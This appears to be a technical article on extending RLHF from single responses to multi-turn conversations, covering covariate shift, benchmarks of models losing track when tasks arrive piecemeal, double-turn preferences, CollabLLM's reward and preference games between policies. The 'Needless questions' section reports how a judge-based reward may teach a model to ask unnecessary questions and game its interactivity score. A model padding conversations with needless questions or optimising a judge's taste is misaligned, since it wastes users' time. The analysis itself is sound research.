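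$$s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$$

The action is the assistant's response y_h, which the policy π picks with probability π(y_h | s_h). The user then writes x_{h+1}, which comes from a probability distribution T(· | s_h, y_h) that the policy can influence but not control. Adding both messages to the transcript gives the next state. After H responses, the complete conversation receives one reward, and training looks for the policy that makes the average reward as high as possible:

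$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_H, y_H)\,\big]$$

The average covers different opening messages, different responses and different user replies. In this model, the worth of a single response is its Q-value, the expected final reward if the policy gives that response now and then carries on as usual:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_H, y_H) \mid s_h, y_h\,\big]$$

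InstructGPT is the case H = 1. The prompt is x₁, the policy writes y₁, and the reward model scores the pair. Nobody replies, so T is not used, and a response's Q-value is its score. A chat prompt with ten earlier messages still has H = 1, because all ten messages are part of x₁.

PPO treats each token as an action, but this doesn't make the training multi-turn. The state after each token is the previous text plus that token, so it is completely predictable once the token is chosen. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a multi-turn method must also handle the text a person writes between the model's turns.

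### Dialogue data in the first chat systems

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with InstructGPT's methods but collected the data somewhat differently. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with a model suggesting text. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT demonstrations, which it converted to a dialogue format. To get comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and sampled several alternatives for trainers to rank. The rankings therefore compared single messages rather than the courses a conversation could take. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that the model would ideally ask what an ambiguous question meant, but usually guessed.

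Anthropic's early data came from live conversations. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons, and the team collected roughly 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

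Anthropic's workers had written the requests themselves, so unlike InstructGPT's labelers, they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. But they chose between two responses before writing their next message, so their choice couldn't reflect how the rest of the conversation went.

For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues cut these transcripts off after a user message and used them as prompts, along with a larger number of prompts that a language model had written. The policy wrote one response to each prompt. The team planned to train on several consecutive responses in later work, and noted that this would require a separate model to write the human side.

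### Covariate shift

The earlier responses in Anthropic's training prompts came from other models, but in use, a policy's context contains its own earlier responses. This is an example of covariate shift, a mismatch between the contexts a model is trained on and those it is used on.

Suppose the older models gave short, accurate first answers, while the new policy tends to give long ones that assume things the user never said. Few of its training prompts will contain such mistakes, so it gets little practice at recovering when the user objects. If it then responds badly, the transcript becomes even less like the training prompts. Gao and colleagues compare this to a known problem in imitation learning, where a system trained only to copy an expert can drift into situations the expert never faced.

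Bai and colleagues found signs of covariate shift in their models. During training, their reward model predicted a much larger improvement over the starting model than crowdworkers' choices later showed. One difference was that the policy finished stored conversations during training, while in the crowdworker tests the models being compared wrote every response. When the team ran the same reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, it predicted a smaller improvement, and this change of context explained a significant part of the overestimate. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's own earlier responses, though, because the crowdworkers also wrote new messages and each conversation mixed responses from two models.

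Each conversation meant to provoke harm continued from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of handling a dangerous request well. Bai and colleagues say their models could learn to refuse from this data, but not to explain why a request was harmful or talk the person out of it. They recommend letting conversations continue from the better response.

Developers can reduce covariate shift by collecting new conversations with the latest policy. Anthropic did this about once a week for five weeks. In a controlled comparison with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the model trained partly on the newer data. Some of that gain probably came from having more comparisons between good responses, which had been scarce. Even with new transcripts, training still scores each response on its own.

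### Credit for what a response leads to

When an episode ends before the user replies, the reward can't reflect how the response affects the rest of the conversation. This is partly a limitation of the training algorithm. Even if labelers rated complete conversations, InstructGPT's version of PPO would have no way to pass a rating back to responses from earlier turns.

The labels are also a limitation, because even an algorithm that could pass rewards back would learn the wrong lesson if labelers had judged each response without seeing what followed. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller who asks too high a price, which looks bad by itself but may be a sensible opening move in a negotiation. They also give the example of a chatbot that asks for more details. Unless labelers see the user's reply and what the chatbot does with it, they can hardly tell whether asking was better than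 answering directly.

An invented example shows how large the loss can be. A user asks a question that 60% of people mean one way and 40% mean another, and the policy can't tell which this user means. If it answers the more common reading, it satisfies 60% of users. If it asks which they mean, it satisfies 90% one turn later, and the other 10% give up or get a poor answer anyway. With a reward of 1 for a satisfied user and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is 0.6 for the direct answer and 0.9 for the clarifying question.

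Now suppose raters compare the two responses without seeing the next turn, and interpret the question in the same proportions as users. Raters with the first reading choose the direct answer because it is correct and the clarifying question tells them nothing. Raters with the second reading choose the clarifying question because the direct answer is wrong. The direct answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it 0.41 points higher. This may understate the direct answer's advantage, because some raters with the second reading might also find the clarifying question unhelpful.

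With a KL penalty as small as InstructGPT's, a policy that fully optimised this reward would give the direct answer almost every time. Real training stops well before that point, but it still pushes the policy towards the direct answer, which satisfies fewer users.

A direct answer is sometimes better than a clarifying question. If 95% of users meant the first reading, answering directly would satisfy more of them than asking would, and it would save everyone a turn. Users can also correct a wrong answer. If 60% meant the first reading, and half of the rest corrected the answer and then got what they wanted, the direct answer would end up satisfying 80% of users. If three quarters of the rest did so, it would satisfy 90%, and asking would have no advantage. To judge which response is better, raters therefore need to know, or at least predict, how users will react.

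### How models do when a task arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when users reveal a task gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards". In one instruction, a school mathematics problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long until he is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give the rate, the target and the melting, one fact at a time. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

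GPT-4o-mini played the user and had access to all the shards. At each turn it revealed at most one, choosing the shard that best fitted the conversation and rephrasing it. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. According to the 2026 conference version of the paper, each conversation was scored by its best answer, so a model could make several attempts, while the single-turn test allowed only one.

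The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with ten runs for each combination of model, instruction and format, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are the average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average with complete instructions:

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
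| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, revealing the shards one at a time lowered scores by an average of 39%. When models received all the shards in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The paper also reports a drop from 90% to 65%, but this seems inconsistent with its own table, in which no model averages 90% over the six tasks even with complete instructions.

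Stronger models lost about as much performance as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two shards was enough to lower performance. But neither of those models got worse at translation when a document arrived two sentences at a time, probably because new sentences rarely change how earlier ones should be translated.

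Laban and colleagues divide the drop into lost aptitude and lost reliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average (15% in the conference version), while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, good and bad runs were about 50 points apart.

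These measures need care when a task is pass or fail. The paper gives an invented case in which a model at first solves nine of ten instructions in every run, and later solves each of those nine in only six or seven runs out of ten. Its aptitude stays at 90 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 90, so the whole loss counts as lost reliability. The real results show that models could usually still solve a task in some runs, but not that unreliability and lost ability have different causes.

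Answering too early seems to be part of the problem. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations where the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This correlation may not be causal, because models may answer early more often on certain kinds of problem. The answers also got longer with each attempt, as if models were adding to old answers instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.

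Another test gives stronger evidence that the earlier turns hurt performance. The simulated user revealed the shards one at a time, then repeated them all in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it got the same list with no prior conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation, most likely its own wrong attempts, lowered its score by about 14 points.

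### Results for newer models

The drop has become somewhat smaller. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had tested newer models on the same six tasks and found an average drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) adapted the method to questions that require combining several facts, with a search system supplying documents at each turn. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4, answer quality dropped by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%. Gemma-4-31B's answer quality fell by only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled.

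Rewording mattered much more here than in Laban and colleagues' experiment. Without a search system, the models' scores fell by 4.0 points, 2.5 from rewording the question as a list of clues and 1.5 from spreading the clues over several turns. With search, rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points and spreading out the clues raised them by about 0.6, averaged over seven search methods. Handa and Azad suggest that each extra turn gave the search system another chance to find evidence it had missed, which hid some of the harm done by the conversational format. When the search found all the relevant passages in both formats, models still scored 11.6 points lower in conversation.

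Other 2026 tests also show lower scores later in a conversation, but the later requests differ from the earlier ones and may be harder. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on later ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The researchers caution that this drop does not isolate the effect of the conversation itself, partly because the judge could not see tool results from earlier requests.

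### Whether single-turn RLHF is the cause

Single-turn RLHF could well produce failures like these. If raters prefer complete answers over clarifying questions, a model will learn to answer before it has the facts it needs. It will also get little practice at correcting its own mistakes if its training prompts rarely contain them.

But Laban and colleagues varied how users presented a task, not how developers trained the models. They also didn't test pretrained versions of the models, so RLHF could have made the problem worse, left it unchanged or reduced it. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same data, one with H = 1 and one with a larger H, and compare them in conversation. Gao and colleagues ran similar experiments and report that multi-turn training helped most at later turns.

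Supervised fine-tuning is another plausible cause, because most demonstrations are complete answers and could teach a model to answer immediately. Another is that models use long contexts unevenly. In the summary task, 20% of the citations in eighth-turn summaries were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% for documents from the second or third. A model with this weakness would miss facts from the middle of a conversation even if it waited for them before answering.

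Some of the drop may also come from the simulated user. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that this user is passive and never corrects a model's wrong assumptions, whereas many people would. Laban and colleagues think their test is, if anything, too easy, because the simulated user always provides all the information and never gives up. Both points are reasonable, so the drop for real users could be larger or smaller than 39%.

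A remedy can work without showing what caused the lost performance. *Intent Mismatch* recovered much of that performance by rewriting the user's input, while *Found in Conversation* (2026) used further training. It first used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to hold back their answers in the intermediate turns, then trained them to respond at the last turn as they would have if they had received everything at once. This largely closed the gap without any reward for how a conversation turned out. But the method needs a complete version of each instruction to learn from, and in many real conversations the user hasn't worked out the complete instruction.

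## Judging a response by simulated later turns

The smallest change to the InstructGPT method that makes preference labels reflect how a user replies is to let the conversation run for one more exchange before assigning the label. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) call the resulting labels double-turn preferences in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

### One more exchange before the label

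One of their examples is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and other soccer players, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Neither model asked which sport the user meant.

To label responses to such a question, the researchers start with several model-written clarifying questions and one model-written direct answer. They also create simulated users, each of whom expects a particular answer. Every simulated user replies to each clarifying question based on the answer it expects. A model then gives a final answer, and a program checks whether it matches the expected one. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score is the share who expected that answer. In each pair, the response with the higher score is preferred. Ties between a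 clarifying question and a direct answer go to the direct answer, because it saves the user a turn.

If one simulated user means soccer and another means American football, a direct answer that names the right soccer player satisfies one of the two and scores 50%. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers both correctly, the question scores 100% and is preferred. But if the model doesn't know who the highest-paid quarterback is, asking also scores 50%, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. The label therefore depends both on whether the request is ambiguous and on whether the model can use the reply.

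Averaging over users keeps minority readings that a majority vote would discard. However, the method simulates one user for each distinct answer in the dataset, so a rare reading counts as much as a common one. If 95% of people meant soccer, the two readings would still count equally. This makes asking for clarification look more useful than it would be to a realistic mix of users.

### Results on short factual questions

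Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then trained them with DPO on the double-turn preferences. The DPO questions came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with short answers from up to five annotators. The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, which adds answers for other readings of NQ-Open questions. Of the test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each, and 788 had a single answer.

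For comparison, the researchers labeled the same pairs of clarifying questions with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. These are the F1 scores, which measure how well the set of answers a system gives matches the set the simulated users expect:

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
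| Always asks, fine-tuned on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The reported gain of about 5% is the difference between the two kinds of label, which ranges from 4.4 to 5.6 points. The models in this comparison always ask a question, so the gain comes from better questions rather than more frequent ones.

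Oddly, the gain was larger on unambiguous questions, which have only one answer. For Llama 2, double-turn labels added 7.3 points on these and 2.5 on ambiguous ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. One reason may be that the simulated users gave hints. GPT-4 played the users in the test and had the expected answers. The researchers told it not to reveal them and rejected any reply that contained the answer word for word, but this filter missed partial clues. For example, one question was how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include. The model responded by asking which islands the user meant. The simulated user replied that it meant all the islands and islets, and the model then gave the expected answer, "607 islands and islet", while a model that answered directly gave 600.

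Training could have encouraged questions that elicit hints. Only about 10% of NQ-Open's training questions have more than one distinct answer, so most of the preferences came from a single simulated user, with no disagreement to resolve. One clarifying question could still score higher than another if the simulated user's reply helped the model find the answer. The researchers did address a related problem, that the policy might adapt to GPT-4's habits, by using a different simulated user for training, a smaller model they had fine-tuned for the job.

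Another limitation is that one model asked the question and a separate one answered after the reply. Combining them into one model, as a chatbot would normally require, lowered F1 to 28.7 for Llama 2, 34.6 for Llama 3 and 31.4 for Gemma. These scores are still higher than those from single-turn labels.

The models that could choose whether to ask did so about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report a 3% gain in the accuracy of this choice. On their main measure, a direct answer is the right choice only if the question is unambiguous and the answer is correct. Their models beat the best alternative on this measure by 1.8 points with Llama 2, 3.6 with Llama 3 and 4.1 with Gemma. For Llama 3 and Gemma, the best alternative was to choose at random while asking equally often. The models were barely better than chance at identifying the questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous, at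 about 54% compared with 51% to 52%. Double-turn preferences therefore improved the usefulness of the models' questions much more than their ability to decide when to ask.

### The multiturn-aware reward

Double-turn preferences look one exchange ahead and count only correct answers. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and also consider the user's effort and experience. They score a response by generating several possible continuations of the conversation and averaging the rewards of the resulting conversations. In the notation used earlier for multi-turn conversations, the multiturn-aware reward of a response y_h in state s_h is

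$$\text{MR}(y_h \mid s_h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(s_h, y_h, f \mid g)\big]$$

where g is the user's goal and f is a possible continuation, written by the assistant and a simulated user. This is close to the response's Q-value, except that a simulated user replaces the real one and the continuation may stop before the conversation would have ended.

The reward for a conversation t has three parts:

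$$R^*(t \mid g) = R_{\text{task}}(t, g) - \min(\lambda\, n(t),\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}(t)$$

R_task measures task success by extracting the final solution from the conversation and comparing it with a reference solution. The next term is a length penalty, where n(t) is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. R_judge is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for the conversation's interactivity, meaning how well the assistant engages with the user and works out what they need.

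Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents, which vary more in length. A coding conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.5 points. The penalty reaches its limit of 1 at 2,000 tokens and stays there for longer conversations.

The window w is the maximum number of later turns in each continuation, where one turn is a user message and the assistant's response. With w = 0 there is no continuation, so the score depends only on the conversation up to and including the response being scored. This is the single-turn case, although the reward can still include length and interactivity. The main experiments used w = 2 and three continuations per response, so scoring one response could require six simulated user messages and six further assistant responses.

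GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It was prompted to play a person with a particular goal, start with vague requests, keep its messages short and sometimes make mistakes. For document tasks, it was also given a finished article that represented what the user wanted and instructed not to copy it.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks for a function to clean a table of data but doesn't say what to do with missing values. The user's goal, which only the simulated user knows, is to fill them in. Response A is a complete function that deletes the rows with missing values. Response B asks how to handle them. With w = 2 and λ = 0.0005, the sampled continuations might look like this:

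| Response and continuation | Task success | Tokens | Length penalty | Judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the user notices the problem and the assistant fixes it | 1 | 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A2: the user doesn't notice | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| A3: the user notices, but the new code fails | 0 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| B1: the user explains and the code works | 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
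| B2: the user explains after some confusion and the code works | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| B3: the user explains, but the code has another error | 0 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A averages 0.13 and B averages 0.90, so training would favour B, the question. B's lead of 0.77 comes from task success (0.33), length (0.17) and interactivity (0.27). With w = 0, both responses would get 0 for task success, because A's function is wrong and B contains no function. Their totals could then differ only because of length and the judge's score.

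Several training methods can use these scores. For supervised fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues kept the best-scoring response at each turn and continued the conversation from it. For DPO, they paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones. They also trained some of the resulting models further with PPO or another round of DPO, using new conversations generated with the current policy. None of these methods needed human labels or a separately trained reward model.

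### Results in simulated conversations

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. In the document task, the assistant helped write an article, and BLEU measured how closely its wording matched that of an original article from the website Medium. In the coding task, tests checked whether the final program worked. In the mathematics task, an LLM judge compared the final answer with the correct one.

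They compared the trained models with the original Llama model and with the same model under a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions and suggest next steps. The paper calls the original model pretrained, but *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* identifies it as the Instruct version, which had already been through RLHF. The table compares these baselines with the version of CollabLLM that had the additional round of DPO:

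| Task and measure | Llama-3.1-8B | With proactive prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: programs that pass, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics: correct answers, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
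| Mathematics: tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline. This is the mean of relative gains of 5.1% for documents, 18.2% for code and 32.0% for mathematics, or 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points in absolute terms. The mathematics set had 200 problems, so the gain there corresponds to solving 33 instead of 25, and chance could account for much of a difference that small. CollabLLM still failed on most of the coding and mathematics problems.

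The reported gain in interactivity was much larger, at 46.3%. It would be about 44% if the mathematics comparison used the proactive baseline, as the other two do, instead of the original model. But the reward included a judge's interactivity score, so a higher score mainly shows that the policy learned what the reward encouraged. The reward also directly encouraged the reduction in length, which averaged 13.3%. Task success was part of the reward too, but an original article or a set of tests provides a more independent check than a judge's opinion of how engaging a conversation was.

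GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this experiment therefore can't show whether the policy adapted to that simulator's particular behavior.

To test whether simulating later turns helps, Wu and colleagues trained models on the document task with six different rewards. Three used only the immediate response: a judge's helpfulness rating, task success alone, and the complete reward with w = 0. The other three used windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns. Models trained with these three rewards did better than those trained with the immediate ones, and longer windows generally helped. They chose w = 2 as a compromise between the results and the computation needed to generate continuations.

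Document quality barely differed, however, with all six BLEU scores between 36.5 and 37.3. Interactivity varied more, from 0.54 to 0.70, and average length ranged from 1,840 to 2,190 tokens. On this task, looking ahead mostly changed how the conversation went and had little measurable effect on the finished document. Real improvements may not have raised BLEU scores, though, because a good article can use quite different words from the original.

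In one coding example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One response gave complete code, but it removed punctuation and common words, which the user wanted to keep. The other asked about the user's preferences first. The helpfulness judge gave the complete code a higher score, but the multiturn-aware reward with w = 2 or 3 was much higher for the questions, which led to a program that passed all the tests.

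### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants from the table above, without knowing which. The assistants were the original model, the model with the proactive prompt, and CollabLLM. Participants rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the final document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

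The abstract reports that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% with the original model. The reported figure matches the difference between these shares, so it is in percentage points. The difference depends on the cutoff and falls to 2.9 points for ratings of 8 or higher, where the shares were 91.4% and 88.5%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the original model. If those were the group sizes, the 17.6-point difference is on the borderline of what chance could plausibly produce.

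The difference in average ratings was smaller. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* post reports gains over the best baseline of 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, on the ten-point scale. But people spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the proactive prompt, so prompting the original model to ask questions made the work slower. Some participants said the prompted model kept asking the same questions.

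Ratings for the original model also fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those for the other two assistants rose. One person complained that the original model just agreed with almost everything. Another said CollabLLM's questions had prompted ideas that were completely new to them. These comments fit the purpose of the training, but they can't show how common such experiences were.

The study is valuable because real people wrote the user's turns, but its design favoured assistants that ask questions. Before the conversation, participants had to answer at least six questions about what they wanted to write. The instructions told them not to paste in all their notes at once and asked them to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges. The study therefore couldn't test whether an assistant could have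 produced a good document from a single detailed message, and it gave users who would have ignored a clarifying question in everyday use a reason to answer it.

### Goals without a reference solution

The task part of the reward needs a reference solution, and most everyday requests, such as asking for help with a personal statement, don't have one.

The reference is needed only during training. Wu and colleagues' user study offers some evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to other tasks, because participants wrote their own documents and the model had no reference to match. The behaviour of asking for clarification also transferred from coding to Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. The model trained on coding asked for it on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model and 15.4% for GPT-4o.

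The method still depends on references, because the training conversations came from tasks where a reference was available. In the document task, the simulated user could even read the finished article that served as its goal. Many real users work out what they want during the conversation, and sometimes because of it. A reward based on a fixed goal could penalise an assistant for suggesting a better goal, since a document that followed the suggestion would match the reference less closely.

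Developers can choose another measure of success. For writing, the *CollabLLM* project page (2025) suggests clarity or persuasiveness. An LLM judge could score these without a reference, but the reward would depend more on the judge's taste. Double-turn preferences have a similar limitation because they require a list of answers users might expect.

### Needless questions

The interactivity score could reward a policy for asking about details it could reasonably have assumed. The judge's instructions describe a highly interactive assistant as one that "asks all relevant questions" and addresses the user's needs. The lower ratings describe assistants that ask fewer relevant questions, and no rating mentions asking too many.

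The length penalty discourages this, but only weakly for documents. An increase of 0.2 in the judge's score offsets 400 extra tokens in a coding conversation and 2,000 in a document conversation. Zhang and colleagues' labels include no bonus for interactivity, and they rank a direct answer above a question that doesn't help more users get their answer.

On the project page, Wu and Galley argue that asking repeated questions without making progress is inefficient, and that the reward lets the model learn when to ask and when to answer. The shorter conversations and the time saved in the user study support this argument. If CollabLLM had asked mostly useless questions, people would probably have taken longer to finish, as they did with the proactive prompt.

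The Abg-CoQA results are less favourable. CollabLLM answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the original model, so it asked needless questions almost three times as often. Wu and colleagues describe its accuracy on clear questions as high and emphasise the average of its accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions, which rose from 53.3% to 62.6%. But that average gives the two types equal weight. If a needless question is as bad as a missing one, CollabLLM does better than the original model only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

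The paper also contains signs that CollabLLM asks unnecessary questions. In the NLTK conversation, it asked which version of the library the user had. The simulated user didn't know, and the assistant wrote a correct program anyway. One participant in the user study complained that CollabLLM had asked them to repeat information they had already given.

No ablation removed the judge's score while keeping the simulated continuations, so it is unclear how many of the extra questions CollabLLM learned to ask because they led to better results, and how many because the judge rewarded asking questions.

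## Learning from preferences between whole conversations

Double-turn preferences and the multiturn-aware reward use later turns to judge a single response. Shani and colleagues instead have the policy hold two conversations from the same starting point, and a rater picks the one that is better as a whole.

### One label for two conversations

The two conversations start from the same context, such as the topic of a lesson. They can differ from the first message onward, because the policy samples its responses and the user may react differently. The rater prefers one complete conversation, c, to the other, c′, with probability P(c ≻ c′).

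Shani and colleagues argue that only a complete conversation shows whether it achieved its purpose. They note that a clarifying question is hard to judge before the user replies, and that even labels that account for later turns compare only responses that follow the same earlier conversation. Such a comparison shows which response is the better way to continue, but not how the resulting conversation compares with ones that took a different course earlier.

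The drawback is that each label carries little information. A labeler who ranked nine responses for InstructGPT supplied 36 comparisons, while someone who reads two ten-turn lessons supplies only one, which doesn't show which of the twenty responses led to the preference. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) say in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that such pairs are often impractical to collect for long conversations. Shani and colleagues used a language model instead of human labelers.

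### Multi-turn RLHF

One of the two methods keeps InstructGPT's scalar reward. The reward model takes a complete transcript c and returns a single score r(c), and training fits these scores to the preferences with the Bradley–Terry model.

Reinforcement learning then maximises the average score minus a KL penalty. The penalty has to cover a conversation that the policy only partly writes. A conversation's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for its responses and the user's probabilities for the replies. The user's factors are the same whether the policy or the reference model is talking, so they cancel in the ratio:

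$$\log \frac{\Pr_{\pi}(c)}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(c)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)}$$

The penalty for a conversation is therefore the sum of the penalties at each turn, and computing it requires no knowledge of the user's probabilities. Subtracting it from the final score gives a regularised Q-value for each response:

$$Q_h(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(c) - \beta \sum_{j=h}^{H} \text{KL}_j \;\Big|\; s_h, y_h \Big]$$

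where KL_j is the divergence between the policy and the reference at turn j. Shani and colleagues prove that the difference between two policies' overall results breaks down into differences at individual turns, so the algorithm can improve the whole conversation by improving the choice at each turn. The new policy after iteration k is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\; \pi_k(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\; e^{\,\eta\, Q_k(s, y)}$$

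where η is the learning rate. The last factor favours responses with high Q-values, while the other two hold the new policy near the reference and the current policy.

Suppose β is 0.1, the policy still equals the reference, and it gives two responses a probability of 50% each. Their Q-values are 0.6 and 0.5. The theoretical learning rate for the first iteration is 6.67, which raises the better response's probability to 66%. If the Q-values never changed, that probability would settle at 73% over further iterations. The policy would then be proportional to the reference times e^(Q/β), which is the formula DPO starts from, with the Q-value in place of the reward.

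A language model has too many possible responses to apply this update directly. The implementation instead samples conversations and raises the probability of responses that led to better results than a value network predicted. That network makes one prediction per turn, because the theory treats a complete response as a single action.

### A game between policies

Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), the other method, uses a preference model instead of a scalar reward. The model takes two conversations and outputs the probability that the first is better. Since it can't score a single conversation, a policy can only be judged relative to another policy.

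Shani and colleagues therefore describe training as a game. Each player chooses a policy, the two policies hold conversations from the same context, and a player's payoff is the probability that the rater prefers its conversation. The goal is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. The game is symmetric, so this policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The full version charges each player a KL penalty for moving away from the reference, and this makes the equilibrium unique.

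The Q-value changes in only one place. The chance of beating an opponent π′ replaces the score:

$$Q_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, P(c \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{j=h}^{H} \text{KL}_j \;\Big|\; s_h, y_h \Big]$$

The policy continues from turn h, but its opponent starts from the beginning of the conversation and may never reach the situation at turn h. It starts from the beginning because a rater compares complete conversations, so even a good response in a bad situation is compared with conversations that avoided the situation.

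MTPO uses this Q-value in the same update as multi-turn RLHF, and the opponent is always the current policy. In practice, the policy generates two conversations from each context, and the preference model's output is the final reward. A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a blend of the current policy and the reference policy for self-play. It did better in the experiments, possibly because the blend produces more varied conversations, which the preference model can distinguish more easily.

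Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium. After k iterations, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

$$\frac{32\,H M^2}{\beta^2 (k+1)}$$

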